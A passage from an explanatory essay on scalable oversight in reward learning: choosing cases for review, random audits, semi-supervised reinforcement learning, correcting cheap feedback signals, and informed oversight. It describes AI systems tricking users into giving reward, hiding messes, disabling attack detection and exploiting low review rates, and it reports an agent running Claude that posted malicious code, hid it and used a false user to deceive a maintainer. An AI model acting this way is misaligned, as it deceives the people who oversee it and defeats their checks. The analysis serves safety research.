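Differences in what the researchers selected may explain much of the conflict. Asghari and colleagues selected pairs of answers to the same prompt, and many such pairs are nearly identical. When they asked their model whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A person's choice between the first two would provide almost no information, so avoiding such pairs can help a lot. Ye and Benton's expert wrote detailed critiques, which are likely to be informative whichever piece of work is selected.

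Scale may matter too. Ye and Benton chose five to ten examples from a pool of about 100 to put in a prompt. They did not test selection with fine-tuning, which used thousands of judgments and gave their best results. Asghari and colleagues made thousands of selections and updated their ensemble throughout, so its disagreements could continue to reflect what the reward model still had to learn.

The studies also measured uncertainty differently. Oh and colleagues picked the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, and then the pairs of answers that the policy rated furthest apart, without using an ensemble. A large gap suggests that the policy already strongly favors one answer, so feedback on these pairs may add little. Their result is therefore weak evidence against choosing by ensemble disagreement, which they did not test. But the 2017 study did use an ensemble, so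 a better measure of uncertainty can't be the whole explanation.

Disagreement may also lead to questions whose answers don't matter. A robot's reward models may disagree most about strange ways of falling over that no good policy would try. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) supports this idea. In its analysis of training on stored data, reducing uncertainty is most useful in directions that good policies are likely to take.

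Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give a simple example of misdirected questions. One answer is good and two are equally bad. An existing method keeps producing the bad answers because its estimates of how each compares with the good one are uncertain. But it asks people to compare the two bad answers with each other, which doesn't resolve that uncertainty. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16 percent, this can continue for an exponentially long time.

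Random choice should do best when the system's ordinary output contains plenty of useful cases, which is how Oh and colleagues explain their result. It should do worse when good answers rarely appear by chance. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes passive sampling as inefficient in that situation. The choice also depends on how much effort each judgment takes. A twentyfold increase in computing time is hard to justify when another model supplies the feedback, but it could be worthwhile if each judgment took an expert half an hour.

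### Keeping some reviews random

Selection has a drawback that these experiments did not measure. When developers choose cases for their informativeness, the reviewed cases are no longer a random sample, so Christiano's guarantee no longer applies. Choosing by disagreement is especially risky because reward models trained on the same judgments can make the same mistake. In the system that Singhal and colleagues built, prompts on which the ensemble agrees get no outside feedback, and the policy trains on the ensemble's own judgments. If every model in the ensemble overrates an answer, nobody will review it, and training will encourage more answers like it.

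The simplest remedy is to reserve some reviews for random cases. If 20 of the 100 daily reviews are random, the guarantee still holds, but it rests on a smaller sample. A year without errors in the random reviews would show that the error rate was below about 1 in 2,400, instead of 1 in 12,000.

Reweighting uses all the reviews. Suppose reviewers check 50 of the 1,000 flagged decisions each day and 50 of the others, choosing at random within each group. A flagged decision then has a 1 in 20 chance of review, and any other decision has about a 1 in 200,000 chance. To estimate total errors, the developers count each error found among the flagged decisions as 20 errors and each one found among the others as 200,000. The estimate is right on average but very unstable. If the flags miss one error a day, reviewers will find one of those missed errors only about once every 550 years.

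A system that can tell which of its decisions look routine could also exploit the unequal review rates, because reviewers are 10,000 times less likely to check those decisions. Developers could multiply the penalties by the same weights, so that errors in both groups would carry the same average penalty. This is Saunders's rule again, and it still requires the system to respond to a penalty it may never have received.

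## Learning from decisions no human reviewed

A system will make far more decisions than people can judge, however developers choose the cases for review. The last remedy in "Efficient feedback", semi-supervised learning, uses the unjudged decisions too. Suppose a developer has ten photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" and ten thousand without labels. The unlabelled photographs may show that the animals fall into two groups, and a few labels are then enough to identify which group is cats. In a May 2016 essay, Christiano extended this idea to systems that take actions and called it semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

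### Rewards in only some episodes

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as a game or a conversation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system sees a reward for every episode. In Christiano's version, it sees the reward for only some episodes, but its success still depends on how well it does in all of them. The episodes with visible rewards may be a random sample, or the system may choose them by active learning.

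Christiano wanted researchers to count practice and feedback together. His example of a total to minimize is N + 1000F, where N is the number of episodes and F is the number that someone judges. An algorithm that needs 10,000 episodes and a judgment on each has a total of about 10 million. One that needs 50,000 episodes but only 500 judgments has a total of 550,000, about 18 times lower, even though it needs five times as much practice.

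A system that ignored the unjudged episodes would learn very slowly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists several ways to use them. One is to have a reward model estimate the missing rewards. Another is to learn how the world works, which needs no judgments. A cleaning robot can find out how far water spreads across a floor even if nobody rates its mopping. If the robot also learns from judged episodes that an empty bin earns a high reward, and from unjudged ones which route usually ends at an empty bin, it can infer that the route is valuable.

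### The reward button

Christiano became interested in the method because of safety. In his example, a user presses a reward button when a system seems to have planned a good party. If the press itself is the reward, the system gains by tricking the user. In the semi-supervised version, the reward comes from a much more careful evaluation of a small share of the parties. The system still sees whether the user presses the button after every party, but only as evidence of what the careful evaluation would find.

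Suppose that half the parties are good, and that an honest user presses the button after 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. A press then raises the chance that a party was good from 50 to 90 percent, so the system learns something from every party. If the system tricks the user into pressing the button every time, a press leaves the chance at 50 percent, so the system gets no real reward from the trick and loses useful evidence.

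It is less clear that the system would try to keep the button informative. A system that planned over its whole period of learning would have a reason to, because better evidence now leads to higher rewards later. But a system that optimizes only the current episode's reward gains nothing from evidence that will help it in the next one. Deception can also seem to work for a while, because a system that estimates missing rewards from button presses will count tricked presses as successes until an evaluation shows otherwise. If people evaluate one party in 100 at random, the system will trick them about 100 times, on average, before they evaluate a party where it did so.

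*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Christiano co-wrote, brought the idea to a wider audience. It describes five research problems about accidents in machine learning, including scalable oversight, or how to supervise AI whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check directly. According to a footnote, the discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning "draws heavily on an informal essay" by one of the paper's authors.

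The paper's example is a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, the robot would satisfy a user who spent a few hours inspecting its work. This inspection is the ground truth, the slow, careful evaluation that training should satisfy. Since nobody has time to inspect the office after every cleaning, the robot also needs proxies, signals that are easier to get and usually agree with the ground truth. It could learn that a user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of an inspection, and later that looking for visible dirt works almost as well and is easier still.

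The robot also has to learn when a proxy fails. It might sweep the mess under the rug if its reward were the user's reaction, but if the reward comes from the inspection, hiding the mess only stops the user's reaction from predicting the reward. Amodei and colleagues suggest that such a robot may have an incentive to communicate openly, because it benefits from as much easily obtained evidence as it can get about how it is doing.

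They also propose testing this with an agent that learns to play Atari games from a few true rewards and otherwise relies on the score shown on the screen. In a harder version, the agent could change the displayed score without changing the real one, and researchers could see whether it learned to leave the display alone.

### Correcting a cheap signal

In February 2016, a few months before the essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, Christiano described a way to learn from a signal that is easy to collect without reproducing its errors. The method can use a series of signals, each harder to collect than the last, but the simplest case has only two. Suppose a website's owners want a model to predict how a careful reviewer would score an answer. Users give every answer a thumbs up or down, and reviewers give a careful score, y, to a random fraction ε of the answers.

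The website trains a model, g, to predict y from both the answer and the users' reaction. It then trains a final model to predict y from the answer alone, because it needs that prediction before any user has reacted. The final model trains on g's prediction for every answer. If a reviewer scored the answer, the website adds a correction of (y − g)/ε to that target.

For example, suppose that g predicts 0.8 for each of 100 similar answers, but the true score is 0.5. If reviewers score one of them, the target for the other 99 is 0.8. The target for the reviewed answer is

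0.8 + (0.5 − 0.8)/0.01 = −29.2.

The average of the 100 targets is exactly 0.5. Dividing by ε makes the error on the reviewed answer also count for the 99 similar errors nobody saw.

The target is therefore unbiased, meaning it equals the true score on average, even if g is bad. With enough data, the final model learns what it would have learned if reviewers had scored every answer. This holds only if the website fits g on different scores from the ones it uses to correct g. Otherwise g could memorise the scores, the corrections would shrink to nothing, and g's errors on other answers would remain. To avoid this without wasting scores, the website can split them in half, fit g on one half and correct it with the other, then swap the halves.

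But a target of −29.2 for an answer worth 0.5 is extremely noisy. For any one answer, the correction is (y − g)/ε with probability ε and zero otherwise, so its variance is ((1 − ε)/ε)(y − g)². Averaging this over all the answers and adding the variance of the true scores gives

variance of the target = Var(y) + ((1 − ε)/ε) × E[(y − g)²],

where the last term is g's mean squared error. The table shows the result when the true scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and reviewers score 1 percent of the answers. Its last column gives the share of answers that reviewers would have to score to get the same variance without a cheap signal.

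| Mean squared error of g | Variance of the target | Equivalent share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3 | 34% |
| 0.19 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 1.3% |
| 1 (g is always 0) | 100 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 150 | 0.67% |

With an error of 0.19, using g helps as much as having about five times as many judgments. Even a well-scaled g needs a correlation of 0.9 with the true score to get its error that low. At a correlation of 0.5, the error is 0.75, and using g is worth only a third more judgments. An error of 1.5 wastes a third of the reviewers' work, which could happen if the system learned to please users with wrong answers after the website fitted g. The website should therefore keep testing g on fresh scores and drop it if a constant guess does better.

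The same arithmetic applies to deception. Suppose users love a misleading answer, so g predicts 1, but a reviewer would give it 0. The target is 1 when nobody reviews the answer and −99 when somebody does, which averages to zero, so deception gains nothing in the long run. But the final model can learn this only from the one case in 100 that a reviewer sees. Saunders's large penalties for rare detections have the same weakness.

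### What experiments have tested

The name soon acquired a second meaning. Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that a system received rewards in some environments but not in others. A robot might get rewards in a laboratory and then have to practise without them in the outside world. Their method treated the robot's own successful behaviour in the first setting as a demonstration and inferred from it what to aim for in the second. This worked better than training a model to predict the reward directly. In Christiano's version, by contrast, the judged episodes can be a random sample of the same work, so the system doesn't have to apply what it has learned about its goal to unfamiliar surroundings.

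The 2017 experiments on robots and Atari games are closer to Christiano's definition, since people judged less than 1 percent of the agents' experience. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova et al., 2020) used stored recordings of a simulated robot arm with limited annotations. The resulting policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, even though the reward models were imperfect. Ye and Benton's work on stories and research plans also fits the pattern.

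These results are good evidence that a system can learn from work that is mostly unjudged. They don't support the safety argument, because no experiment gave the system a user it could trick or a score display it could tamper with.

### The cost of an expensive judge

A system trained by an expensive judge may be unable to compete with one trained on a cheap reward. In an online discussion, a reader asked Christiano why this wasn't a problem for his proposals, in which the overseer might be a person working with AI assistants and would probably cost more to run than other developers' reward functions. Christiano replied that the cost is acceptable only if training needs few enough judgments. If the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the policy, it must judge fewer than a tenth of the policy's actions.

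Judging one action in ten would cost as much as running the policy, doubling the total cost. Christiano aimed for an overhead of about 10 percent, which would allow this overseer to judge one action in 100. Humans would have to judge even less often. If a person costs $1 per judgment and the system spends one cent on each answer, the same overhead allows only one judgment per 1,000 answers.

Christiano thought this might be possible if most of what a system learns is how to affect its surroundings, which it can learn from unjudged episodes. But he called it a big open question. Ye and Benton's results are mixed by this standard. If an expert costs ten times as much as running the policy, their tenfold saving on research plans would leave judging about as expensive as running the policy. Their threefold saving on stories would leave judging over three times as expensive, before counting the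 cost of the reward model.

The reader also suspected that demanding evaluations would affect how the trained system works. A system with a simple reward can estimate, with little computation, how well each of many possible actions would score. A system trained to satisfy a sophisticated overseer has to predict a more complicated judgment each time, so it can consider fewer actions with the same computing power. It could use a rougher prediction, but then it might exploit the prediction's errors, as policies do when they over-optimise a reward model.

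Christiano also replied that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning. That is a good reason to prefer his approach to other cautious ones, but it doesn't help a developer whose rival ignores the risks and uses reinforcement learning with a reward that is easy to compute.

### When careful judges are wrong

The methods so far assume that a careful judgment is correct. Suppose instead that the website's reviewers score every answer 0.5 too high, however long they study it. If they review 1 percent of 10,000 answers without an easily collected signal, the expected squared error of the average score is 0.26. Random error contributes 100/10,000, or 0.01, and the reviewers' bias contributes 0.5², or 0.25. A good easily collected signal reduces the random part to 0.002, but the total falls only to 0.252.

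Christiano recognised this problem in 2016. He imagined asking a system for an original picture and getting a slightly altered copy of an existing one. Even a judge much smarter than the system could miss the copying, because the judge would have to consider every existing picture to rule it out, and the system needs only one to make a copy. For direct supervision to work, he argued, the judge must be better informed than the system about whether an action is good. But the judge may not have access to the computation that produced the action, which is evidence about its quality. He called the task of giving the judge this missing information "informed oversight", and later described it as working out everything the system knows about how good a proposed action is.

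Christiano later gave a more serious example than copied art. Someone asks an AI system to protect a computer network and rewards it when there seems to have been no attack. The system can earn the reward by disabling attack detection. A developer who needed a fifth as many judgments could spend five times as long on each, which would help if a longer investigation revealed the sabotage. But the extra time would help little if the evidence were gone.

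Christiano considered showing the judge how the system reached its decision. If the system consulted a painting, developers could show the judge that painting. This is much harder if the system memorised the painting during training, since the memory is spread through its internal numbers. Developers could also train the system to explain its actions, but an honest explanation sometimes lowers the rating, so training it for high ratings can encourage it to leave things out.

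The reader who had asked about cost proposed a simpler rule, that judges give low ratings to actions they can't understand. Christiano objected that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that a system that avoided them all would lose to less cautious competitors. He also doubted that judges could apply the rule, because any real action has some consequences they understand and many they don't.

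Christiano thought an imperfect reward might be enough, as long as the system couldn't predict where the reward failed to capture what people want and so couldn't aim for those mistakes. This is a more realistic goal than perfection, but trial and error can still find mistakes that nobody predicted, and training will then reinforce them. He listed informed oversight among the harder problems, separately from the resources that complex rewards require, and wrote that there might be inherent limits on how far people can delegate.

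In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) connects the warning to training on human ratings, which rewards systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and reports that systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano gave an example from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The agent then tried to hide what it had done and created a false user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was reasonable.

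The maintainer was not grading the agent, so the incident doesn't show that Claude had learned to game its training. But the agent tried to get a person's approval by deception, like the party planner with the reward button. Its behaviour makes it harder to assume that a capable system won't tamper with the evidence its judges rely on.

*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview from the same month. Christiano expected better graders and fixes for exploited rewards to help for the next few generations of models. But he gave no single current approach a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Patel's summary, the hope is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves as they rapidly improve. People would still have to judge whether that solution was sound, and the estimate in *TASTE* suggests that experienced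 safety researchers often disagree even about research proposals.
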